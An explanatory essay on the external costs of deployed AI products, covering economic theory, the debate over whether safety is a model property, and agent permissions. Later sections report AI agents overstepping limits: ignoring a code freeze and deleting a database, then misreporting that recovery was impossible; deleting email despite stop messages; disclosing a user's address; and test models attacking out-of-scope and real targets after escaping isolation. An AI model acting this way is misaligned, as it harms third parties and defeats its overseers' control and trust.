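# Externalities of deployed AI: costs that appear once models are built into products, and why tests before release miss them

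## What counts as an externality of an AI product

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The factory and its customers agree a price, and nobody compensates the neighbours. AI products have externalities too, because when a company sells an assistant, its use also affects people who neither bought it nor agreed to its use. Many of these effects depend on what the assistant connects to and how many people use it, so a company can test the underlying model carefully and still miss them.

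### One model in three products

If a language model summarises a long email thread and leaves out a deadline, a user who reads only the summary may miss it. The user, who chose the product and pays for it, bears most of the harm. But other people are affected too. The colleague who set the deadline waits for a reply, and the words of everyone in the thread have gone to a software company they may never have heard of.

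If the same model is given permission to send emails, nothing inside the network changes, but a mistake that used to stay on the user's screen can go out under the user's name. A supplier might ship goods that nobody wanted, or a job applicant might receive a rejection meant for somebody else. Neither had any say in whether the user switched the feature on. A stranger can also exploit the permission by writing an email whose text the model treats as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection.

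If an AI assistant sends one message a day from each of 100 million inboxes, and one message in 100,000 does real harm, it will send about 1,000 harmful messages every day. That scale is realistic, since an international review of AI safety by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A single user would wait about 270 years, on average, for the first harmful message, and a trial run of 10,000 messages would contain none about nine times in ten.

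Some costs appear only when a product is widely used. If an update makes the model misread one bank's payment notices, it misreads them for every user at once. And because writing now takes senders almost no effort, everyone with an email address has more to read, including people who have never used the product.

### The words for what changed

The model stayed the same through all three steps. Here, a model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, considered apart from any tools, users or surroundings. An AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and interface, so the summariser and the sender are two systems built on one model. A permission is a right to read, change, send or spend something. Deployment means putting an AI system to work where its outputs can affect real people or systems, whether or not it is sold. A firm that gives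 the sender only to its own staff has still deployed it, because the mail reaches outsiders.

The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or workflow. One firm may do both. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. For example, a system that reads an invitation, checks the calendar, books a room and replies is an agent, while one that waits for the user to press a button before sending a message barely qualifies.

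Pre-release evaluation covers any test of a model or system during training or before launch. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures how well the model does those tasks, for instance how often a summary keeps the facts of the original.
- A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help with something severe, such as building a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. Developers compare the result with a threshold at which they have promised extra precautions.
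- Red teaming sets experts to attack the model or system. It measures what a determined person can make it do within the time and the methods available.
- A small user trial puts the system in front of a limited group under supervision. It measures how those people use it and what goes wrong for them.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe most of this list from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The summariser and the sender likewise pose different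 risks, but both would get the same benchmark score for summaries.

### Costs that nobody can charge for

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou compared what an extra unit of investment yields to the investor (the private net product) with what it yields to society as a whole (the social net product). The two differ when someone selling a service incidentally helps or harms people other than the buyer, and nobody can make those who gain pay or secure compensation for those who lose. In the email case, the deployer is the seller, the user is the buyer, and the supplier with the unwanted order is one of the other people affected.

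Whether damage counts as an externality can depend on the contracts between the people involved. In one of Pigou's examples, a landowner keeps game, and his rabbits overrun the land next door. The neighbour has suffered an uncharged disservice, unless the two men are landlord and tenant, in which case the rent can make up for the damage. Similarly, an assistant that floods the sender's own colleagues with mail costs their common employer money, so the employer has a reason to weigh their lost hours against the time the sender saves. If the mail goes to strangers, no one has the same reason to weigh the recipients' lost time against the sender's savings.

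The divergence changes which messages people send. Suppose a message takes three minutes to write and one minute to read, the reader gets nothing out of it, and the sender writes only when the message is worth more to him than the time it takes to write. He ignores the reader's minute, so he sends a message worth three minutes and ten seconds to him even though the pair lose fifty seconds overall. If the assistant cuts the writing time to almost nothing, he also sends messages worth two minutes to him, which leave the pair better off, and messages worth ten seconds, which each lose the pair fifty seconds. The most the pair can lose on a single message is still the reader's one minute, but if trivial messages are plentiful, many more messages now cause a loss. These losses can occur even when the sender has judged his own interests correctly and the model has written the message perfectly.

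Pigou's definition includes benefits. A lamp at a private front door also lights the street, and he considered scientific research the most important example. An email assistant could reduce fraud for people who never bought it by recognising fraudulent messages and reporting their senders to a shared blocklist. A list of external costs, however long, therefore cannot by itself establish that a product does more harm than good.

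The concept has never had firm boundaries. In *Learning from the debate on externalities*, Lagueux quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who complained in 1970 that the literature still had no clear general definition. Lagueux's explanation is that "externality" is a residual term, a name for whatever economists' picture of the market leaves out. That seems right, and it means that an effect can stop being an externality without any change in the technology, because somebody has found a way to charge for it.

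### Harm in both directions

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the conclusion, easily drawn from Pigou's account, that whoever causes a harm should stop or pay. He argued that the problem is reciprocal. A confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but silencing it would harm the confectioner. For Coase, the question is which harm is more serious. Removing the assistant's permission to send would protect the supplier but deprive every user of the replies it gets right.

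Coase illustrated the point with a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land. Increasing the herd from two steers to three destroys another three tons of crops, worth $3. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he must pay $3 in compensation for the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, the $3 is part of what the third steer costs him, so he chooses the same herd size. Provided that bargaining costs nothing, the liability rule affects which of them ends up richer but not what they produce.

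Bargaining rarely is free of transaction costs, as Coase himself insisted. People must find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Someone who receives a machine-written email can do hardly any of this. She does not know which assistant wrote it, she loses only a minute, and she would have to bargain with a hundred million users. Private bargaining will not correct the outcome in these conditions, so the initial allocation of legal rights affects both how much harm occurs and who bears it.

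Coase's argument suggests that the externalities of AI products mostly won't resolve themselves, because they affect many people, most of whom are scattered and unaware, though he is sometimes cited as if he had shown the opposite about externalities in general. He also warned that a cost to outsiders does not settle what anyone should do until someone has counted the cost of preventing it, and this still applies to AI products.

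### When the harm runs through prices

Much of the public worry about AI concerns people who lose income to it. Economists treat these losses separately from direct effects. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out the usual distinction. In a technological externality, also called a real externality, someone's action directly affects another person's wellbeing or another firm's profit, as smoke does. A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices.

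The classic statement is Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954). Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, credit him with demonstrating that pecuniary externalities do not stop a competitive market from reaching an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient in this sense if no rearrangement could make someone better off without making someone else worse off, so an efficient outcome may still be unfair.

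A translator charges $100 for a job. Software arrives that does it equally well for $60, a price that just covers its cost. If she matches the price, she loses $40 and her client gains $40. If she moves to other work that pays $80 for the same hours, she loses $20 and the client still gains $40. Her loss is real in both cases, but her client gains at least as much. Pigou made much the same argument about canals facing competition from railways, and he called it a fallacy to count the old producers' losses against the newcomer. However, he was writing about owners of plant, such as a canal company's shareholders, who can spread their money across investments in a way that a translator cannot spread her training.

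The result also depends on conditions that often fail. Suppose the translator works through an agency with a fixed rate of $100 and has no other work to go to. She cannot match the software's $60 price, so the client switches to the software and she sits idle. She loses $100 and the client gains $40. The $60 spent on software replaces labour that now goes to waste. The client decided based on her price, which no longer reflected what her time was worth elsewhere.

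Greenwald and Stiglitz generalise this. Price effects change efficiency wherever monopoly, distorting taxes or technological externalities already push prices away from true costs. They show that the same happens where information is imperfect or markets are missing, which is true of practically every economy. In one of their cases, buyers can observe only the average quality of what is on offer, as when employers hire from a pool of applicants they cannot tell apart. Anything that lowers the average then hurts every buyer, and taxes or subsidies could in principle leave everybody better off.

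Insurance is the missing market that matters most for work. Lee and Zeckhauser observe that nobody sells people insurance on their earning ability. In their model, two groups produce different goods and must choose how to produce them before knowing which of two equally likely futures will come. Both groups play too safe. If everyone took somewhat more risk, expected wellbeing would rise for both groups, from 1.2091 to 1.2106 on the model's scale. With different numbers, people take too much risk instead. The gain is tiny and the example is invented, so it proves only that the inefficiency can occur, not how large it is or whether people take too much or too little risk in practice.

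### Four hard cases

An internality is a cost that users impose on themselves and fail to take into account. Someone who lets the summariser read everything and slowly loses track of her own projects has suffered one. If she foresaw this and thought the time saved was worth it, the loss is still a cost but not an internality.

A worker whom software replaces suffers a pecuniary externality. Her loss may be large and unfair, but it is not by itself evidence of market failure. Whether the market failed depends on whether she could have insured herself, whether wages could adjust, and whether she finds other work. The evidence on jobs bears on these questions.

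The website that loses readers to AI answers is a mixed case, and people on both sides of the argument tend to describe only half of it. Readers who leave because they prefer the new product are the canal's customers taking the train. But the AI company may have built its answer out of the website's own pages. Lagueux describes how economists of the 1950s and 1960s wrote production functions with a semicolon, the paid inputs before it and the unpaid ones after. An AI answer would look like this:

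answer = F(chips, electricity, engineers; web pages)

Anything after the semicolon is a real externality, and here it is a benefit that the AI company gets from the website. The harm comes later, because a publisher who receives nothing for a useful page has less reason to write the next one, and if it goes unwritten, readers in general lose it. How far this has happened has to be judged from the evidence on publishers. A paid licence would move the pages to the left of the semicolon and remove that part of the problem, but the competition for readers would remain.

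A chatbot might flatter a user into a bad decision, for example by praising a weak business plan. He chose the product and bears the loss himself, so the loss is an internality if he failed to allow for the flattery. If the company knew the chatbot tended to flatter users and hid it, the sale was defective, which is a complaint between buyer and seller. The harm becomes external when it reaches someone else, such as a spouse whose savings went into the business.

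The clearest externality of the four is the harm to a person whose data leaks through someone else's assistant. For example, a woman sends a friend her new address, the friend later connects an assistant to his inbox, and the assistant passes the address on to a third person. She had no part in buying the assistant, and the subscription price doesn't account for the risk to her. An enforceable right to damages would shift the cost to the company or the friend, but she would first have to learn of the leak and then trace it to an assistant she never knew existed.

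## Whether safety is a property of the model

The summariser and the email sender run on the same model, but only the sender can deliver a rejection letter to the wrong applicant. One could conclude that the danger lies mostly in the product. In the best-known argument of this kind, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without first saying where and how people will use it. They criticise the assumption that safety is a property of the model, which they find behind much work in the field, from red teaming before release to proposals for regulating any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

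### The argument from missing context

The argument's first premise is that the harm an output does depends on who receives it, what comes with it and what the recipient does next. The second is that the model often lacks this information, and that a person with bad intentions can withhold it. If both are true, the model cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It will turn away honest users if it refuses everything open to misuse, and it will help some dishonest ones if it complies.

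Phishing is their main example. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment, and Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own small tests that language models write persuasive ones, tailored to a named person from public information. But the text may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a request to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A marketer could type the same request word for word, and a model that has only those words must treat the marketer and the attacker alike. The only sure way to prevent it from writing phishing emails is therefore to block all email writing.

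Disinformation works similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could accurately summarise real news stories for someone who then adds a misleading frame.

The premise about missing information is the weaker of the two. It fits a model that answers a single request with nothing else to go on, but it fits less well once the model is part of a product that can supply more information. An assistant that opens links could inspect the linked page. A company that hosts a model can look at hundreds of requests from one account together, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that catching misuse this way, after the event, is far easier than building safety into the model. The weakness of this premise hardly damages their conclusion, because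 if the product supplies the missing information, the model's ability to judge a request also depends on the product.

The essay is mainly about misuse, which it takes to include students cheating on homework. It says its reasoning probably applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. It accepts that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, and that training models to refuse such requests is important. It also says explicitly that aligning and red teaming models is not useless.

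They originally listed intimate images made without consent among the exceptions, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. They added that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, but refusing all emails is not. That correction matters more than the exceptions because it means a crude rule inside the model can be the right one even when the model lacks the context to apply it well, provided that wrongly refusing people does little harm.

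The misdirected rejection letter involved no adversary, so an essay about misuse only partly covers it. For accidents, engineering provides better support.

### An older idea in safety engineering

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, has long argued that safety belongs to a whole system and not to its parts. A part can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident because of how it interacts with other parts or with the people in charge. She and her colleague John Thomas use a tool called the functional control structure, which maps who or what controls each process and what feedback those controllers receive.

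*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers of AI products ask for such a map. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The case covered use inside the company but did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight.

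McDermid and colleagues, whose humanoid robot needed different controls in a care home and in a factory, use "downstream" safety to mean assessing a product where it is used. They use "upstream" safety for what developers of frontier models mostly do, which is assess what a general model can do before anyone has decided what it is for. An upstream test might check whether a model could acquire computing resources and run copies of itself. In downstream terms, that ability is not yet a hazard, which engineers define as a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. A model with that ability might cause a catastrophe, but it might instead search for early signs of cancer or fill servers with pictures of cats.

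One car industry standard allows for a "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse without knowing which vehicle it will go into. A member of McDermid's team advised on such a component, a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might put one in every wheel, or one on the rear axle and one in each front wheel, or use them only at the back. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

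Recent writing on AI repeats the engineers' point. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be trivial in one place and grave in another. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes much further and calls claims about safe components "merely technical artifice" when they specify no context of use.

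That last inference is too hasty. Traditional engineers do insist on context, but they also build critical components to a higher standard and demand more rigorous evidence for them as the consequences of failure grow. They would have no reason to do so if the quality of the parts didn't matter.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that safety is not a property of the model may mean any of these:

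- The harm does not depend on the model. Replace it with another, and people outside the transaction are no better or worse off.
- The harm depends on the model and the system jointly. How much a change of model matters varies with what surrounds it.
- The harm is easiest to prevent outside the model, for instance through permissions, filters or defences at the receiving end.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk uses, is inconsistent about whether safety depends on deployment alone or on the model and its deployment together. It claims in a heading that model-level safety "will always fail", and it blames biased hiring systems on unregulated deployment instead of the neural networks inside them. Yet the same passage says only that such failures do not come from badly chosen training objectives *alone*, which implies that both the model and its deployment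 matter. For example, a hiring system that marks women down would do less harm with a fairer model.

Some notation helps to keep the claims apart. Let H(m, s) be the expected cost to others of running model m in system s. Here s stands for everything in the AI system except the model. Take two models, m0 and m1, and two systems, s0 and s1. The interaction between model and system is then

H(m1, s1) − H(m1, s0) − H(m0, s1) + H(m0, s0)

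The interaction is the extra cost to outsiders of switching from m0 to m1 in system s1, minus the extra cost to them of the same switch in s0. It is zero if the switch adds the same cost in both systems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m0 makes 2 serious errors a month for every 1,000 users of an email assistant, and m1 makes 8. In s0, the assistant only drafts emails, and users catch most errors before sending, so an error costs outsiders $1 on average. In s1, the assistant sends the emails itself, and an error costs outsiders $20.

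| Monthly cost to others per 1,000 users (invented) | Model m0 | Model m1 |
|---|---|---|
| System s0: the user sends each draft | $2 | $8 |
| System s1: the assistant sends | $40 | $160 |

Starting from the top left, changing only the model adds $6 and changing only the system adds $38, but changing both adds $158. The remaining $114 (160 − 8 − 40 + 2) is the interaction, the increase that appears only when the two changes are made together. It therefore can't be attributed to the model alone or to the permission alone.

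There is a reason to expect this pattern. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for assessing AI systems that nobody has yet validated in practice, writes the expected loss from failures as a product of three terms: the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure harms someone once the safeguards have acted, and the average severity of the harm. He makes every term depend on the whole configured system. The invented example is simpler, because the model alone sets the number of errors, f(m), and the system alone sets the cost of each, g(s). In that case H(m, s) = f(m) × g(s), and the interaction becomes

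[f(m1) − f(m0)] × [g(s1) − g(s0)] = 6 × 19 = 114

It disappears only if the two models err equally often or an error does equal harm in both systems. In real products, a new permission also gives the model new ways to go wrong, so f would depend on s as well. Srivastava treats misuse and harm from intended behaviour separately, because the technology may not have failed at all in such cases, which include the phishing email.

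A model that added $50 of harm in every system would give zero in the formula, so a zero does not mean that the model is irrelevant. The result also depends on whether harm is compared in amounts of money or in ratios. In the table, m1 costs outsiders four times as much as m0 in both rows, so comparing ratios would show no interaction. Amounts seem the better choice for externalities, because they measure how much the people affected lose.

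The claim that the model makes no difference to safety does hold for some deployments. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That system can do little harm however capable the model is, but this is due as much to the low stakes as to the narrow output. If the two answers were "tumour" and "no tumour", the choice of model would be very important.

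The table alone can't tell us where prevention should happen. With m1 in place, removing the permission to send saves outsiders $152, and going back to m0 saves them $120. Now suppose that users value automatic sending at $200 and that m0 costs $50 more to run. Removing the permission would then leave everyone together $48 worse off, while changing the model would leave them $70 better off. Coase insisted on counting the cost of prevention for this reason.

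Phishing, by contrast, is better handled outside the model. A model that refused to write emails would be nearly useless, whereas email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses have existed for a couple of decades and work fairly well. An assistant that handles refunds is another good case for acting outside the model. If the company's server rejects any refund over a limit, whatever the model produces, that protection still works after the company changes the model.

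### The case for looking at the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. His reply is about prevention, as is their recommendation that defences against misuse should sit "primarily" outside models. That recommendation still leaves room for some interventions in the model, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

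There is a stronger argument for O'Keefe's position. When a developer trains a model to refuse a certain request, that training covers every product that uses the model unaltered, whereas a filter has to be installed by every deployer, and careless deployers are the least likely to install it. Defences further downstream also have externalities. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society. Because any photograph might now be artificial, everybody has to learn to doubt photographs, including people who have never used an image generator. A slightly worse defence inside the model might be preferable if its burden fell on the people who profit from the model.

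Another objection concerns capability. A model that cannot find its way through a company's network will not break into one, whatever permissions it has. An unusually clear example comes from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. As Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it.

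For this one kind of harm, f(m) was apparently zero for Sol under the conditions of the test, so the product was zero whatever f(m) was multiplied by. This is a good reason to test models before anyone builds products on them. It also shows a weakness in another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, bioweapons, where they argued that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the hard steps lay elsewhere. That was a judgement about what a model could add in 2024, and someone has to make it again for each new model. They would probably agree, since they want red teaming to give early warning of new things attackers can do.

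But a model needs more than capability to cause harm. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. An outside attacker would still have to gain access and then avoid any security team that was watching.

A model may also refrain from something it is able to do. A test that AISI reported in September 2026 is the clearest evidence against the view that only the system counts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which testers watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise's limits, in particular supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. Language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing real was harmed. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity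 to see what each model would attempt without them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Only the model varied between these results, and Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's.

In the same experiment, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply was part of the system, but it could affect only a model that asked. AISI also tried new instructions that listed the local components the model was allowed to attack and ruled out everything else. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

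AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that noticed signs of a simulation may have behaved differently. The classifiers were also off, so the percentages describe what the models attempt and do not estimate what the public product would do.

OpenAI's tests rank the two models the other way round. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a flag is not a completed attack. Still, both rankings could be correct. Astra would then be safer for everyday work and more dangerous in a security exercise without safeguards, and nobody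 could say which model is safer without specifying the system. Because the tasks and the scoring changed along with the system, the reversal suggests that safety depends on the system but doesn't measure how much.

### The joint claim survives

Harm depends on the model, as Astra and Sol show, except in systems so limited that no model could do much damage. Whether prevention works best outside the model depends on the harm. It does for phishing, but the model's own refusals matter a great deal for sexual abuse material, and for most accidents someone would have to compare the costs of the two approaches. In general, safety depends on both the model and the system around it.

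In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that one model, Mythos 5, accounted for most of these actions, so the choice of model mattered. AISI also acknowledged that its own design choices and configurations had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

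The joint claim is modest because it leaves open how large the interaction is. To measure that, testers would need to score at least two models in at least two systems, using the same scoring method for all of them. AISI's September comparison of Astra and Sol used only one set of instructions, so it cannot measure the interaction.

Even so, the claim creates a problem for any company that builds on someone else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI products with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze once it is certified. The deployer of a language model may not control when the developer updates it. A deployer that carefully tested m0 with the right to send email could end up running m1 with the same right. In the invented table, the monthly cost to outsiders would rise from $40 to $160, although the deployer had changed nothing.

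## Permissions and the harm an agent can do

The deployer, however, had already made every error more harmful by letting the assistant send email by itself. A language model produces only text, but in an agent, other software reads that text and carries out any commands in it. If a summariser wrongly writes that last spring's messages can be deleted, the user gets bad advice. If the model instead writes a command to delete them, and the software has permission to do so, the software deletes the messages.

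Security engineers limit this kind of damage with a rule called least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An assistant that sorts an inbox needs to read messages and perhaps label them, but not delete them.

Agents often break the rule because they inherit credentials. Someone who connects an agent to her email account may let it use her login, so the agent can do whatever she can do, and the email service can't distinguish its actions from hers. Those rights were reasonable for a person who looks at each message before deleting it. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Apple announced new controls for its Mac operating system because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and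 understanding".

The harm an agent can do with a permission also depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much work that takes. A company with a recent backup can restore a deleted file in minutes, but it can't take back a home address that the agent has sent to a stranger.

### Limits that exist only as words

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from requests in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app for members. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

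The agent had direct access to that database because Replit then used the same database for testing and live data. Lemkin had assumed there were two. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr later concluded that Replit's architecture could not enforce a freeze at all. Lemkin had only asked the agent not to make changes, so it still had the permission he believed he had withdrawn.

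A limit written in a prompt is text the model processes, and it makes some outputs less likely. That is usually enough, but if the model produces the forbidden command anyway, nothing stops the command from running. A limit in the connected system applies after the model issues a command. For example, the database checks whether the agent's account may delete records and refuses if it may not. Within 72 hours of the incident, Replit announced that it would separate the two databases and confine the agent to the development one by default. The same command would then destroy only test data, however the model interpreted its instructions.

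The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and SaaStr did recover its data. The executives listed in the database were third parties, but SaaStr reported no harm to them. Almost all the harm fell on Replit's own customer, so this well-known failure was mainly a matter between buyer and seller.

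A similar case occurred in February 2026. OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their own email and calendars, and its website advertises that it "clears your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds.

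In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained what she thought had happened. Her instruction had worked well on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction removed her instruction. She believed she had permitted only suggestions, but the agent still had permission to delete email. Making suggestions requires only permission to read, and Gmail, which she was using, can give a program read-only access. With that restriction, the agent could not have deleted her email even after losing the instruction.

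Her attempts to stop the agent from her phone failed for a similar reason. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent four messages, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but these were also prompts, and the deletions continued. She stopped the agent by running to the computer and ending the program there, which did not depend on how the model responded to a message.

The evidence for this well-known case is limited. According to AIChief, the news site TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Yue's screenshot shows a command that moves mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so she may have recovered some or all of it. People waiting for her replies could also have been harmed, though these accounts include no examples of this.

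Enforced limits are crude. An email service can forbid all deletion, but it cannot easily enforce a rule like "delete only what I would consider junk". The user has to trust the model's judgement on that or check its decisions herself.

### Approving steps and approving outcomes

Many agents ask users for approval before they act. Techlicious reports that Anthropic found people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve 93% of the requests if that many were sensible.

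Even a careful user can approve every step an agent takes without approving the result. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorise a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm arises in the outcome. Each approval covers only whether one action is acceptable by itself, and a sequence of actions can do much more harm than the total those actions would do separately.

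Huang applies the argument to Replit, where it fits poorly because deleting a live database is a single operation, and a check at that step would have prevented the loss. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, is a better example.

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own* gives the price as 15 Canadian dollars. Muse accepted a stranger's offer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup that evening, all without telling Robb. While the buyer waited outside, an automatic message from Robb's account told him, "Yep, I'm here!" He waited from about 9:15 to 9:38 pm and left a negative rating, according to screenshots described in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address*.

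Robb first objected that he had approved none of this. When he went through the records with Meta's staff, he found that he had given Muse permission to message interested buyers. He could have allowed this once or permanently, and had chosen "Allow Always". According to the Czech site SMARTmania, the messages followed a template that included the pickup address, which Robb had typed in himself. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings, though Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

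Both sides have a point. Robb had approved messages, and a price, an address and a time are each a message. Together, though, they amounted to a sale and an appointment at his home, which he had not approved, and because the permission was for "always", he had no chance to notice as it happened. Muse also wrongly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item, an error that Meta acknowledged. No wording of the permission would have prevented that, but a marketplace that refused any deal below a stored minimum would have kept the suggestion from leading to a sale at that price.

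Robb lost some privacy and got a bad rating. The buyer wasted a trip and part of an evening. His loss was a small but real externality, because he was involved in the keyboard sale but had no say in Robb's choice of Muse. He also couldn't tell which messages came from software, since the agent wrote from Robb's account. They later sorted out the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else. Robb suggested labelling such messages "Sent By Muse", which would give the next buyer a reason to ask a human for confirmation.

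Permission to send messages can do harm that is harder to undo than the harm from permission to delete data, and more of it can fall on other people, even though the permission can seem milder. Lemkin got back the thousands of records that were deleted, but Robb has no way to retrieve his address now that it has been disclosed. The disclosure also exposed anyone who lives with him, and he observed that the visit could have gone far worse at the home of someone more vulnerable.

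One remedy is to specify the outcome in advance. Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify the result. This suits code with good tests, but it suits a doorstep sale less well because no program can verify that a stranger is safe to meet. A less demanding rule would be to ask the user only before irreversible steps. Muse would then have drafted replies freely and asked once, before sending the address. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue. However, an agent could misjudge which steps are reversible, so the connected system would have to enforce the rule.

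### Costs before any launch

These cases all involve products, but events in 2026 show that such costs can also emerge before companies turn models into products.

In July, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an internal-only OpenAI research model. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents that took part directly over six days.

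The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source code repositories, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, The Record reported, but its security team had to review more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what they had done.

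The Australian case began with a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. In June, an internal OpenAI agent doing this research gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or taken personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that security staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, investigated overnight after OpenAI told the agency about the access in September. They needed five days from OpenAI's email to confirm the vulnerability. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

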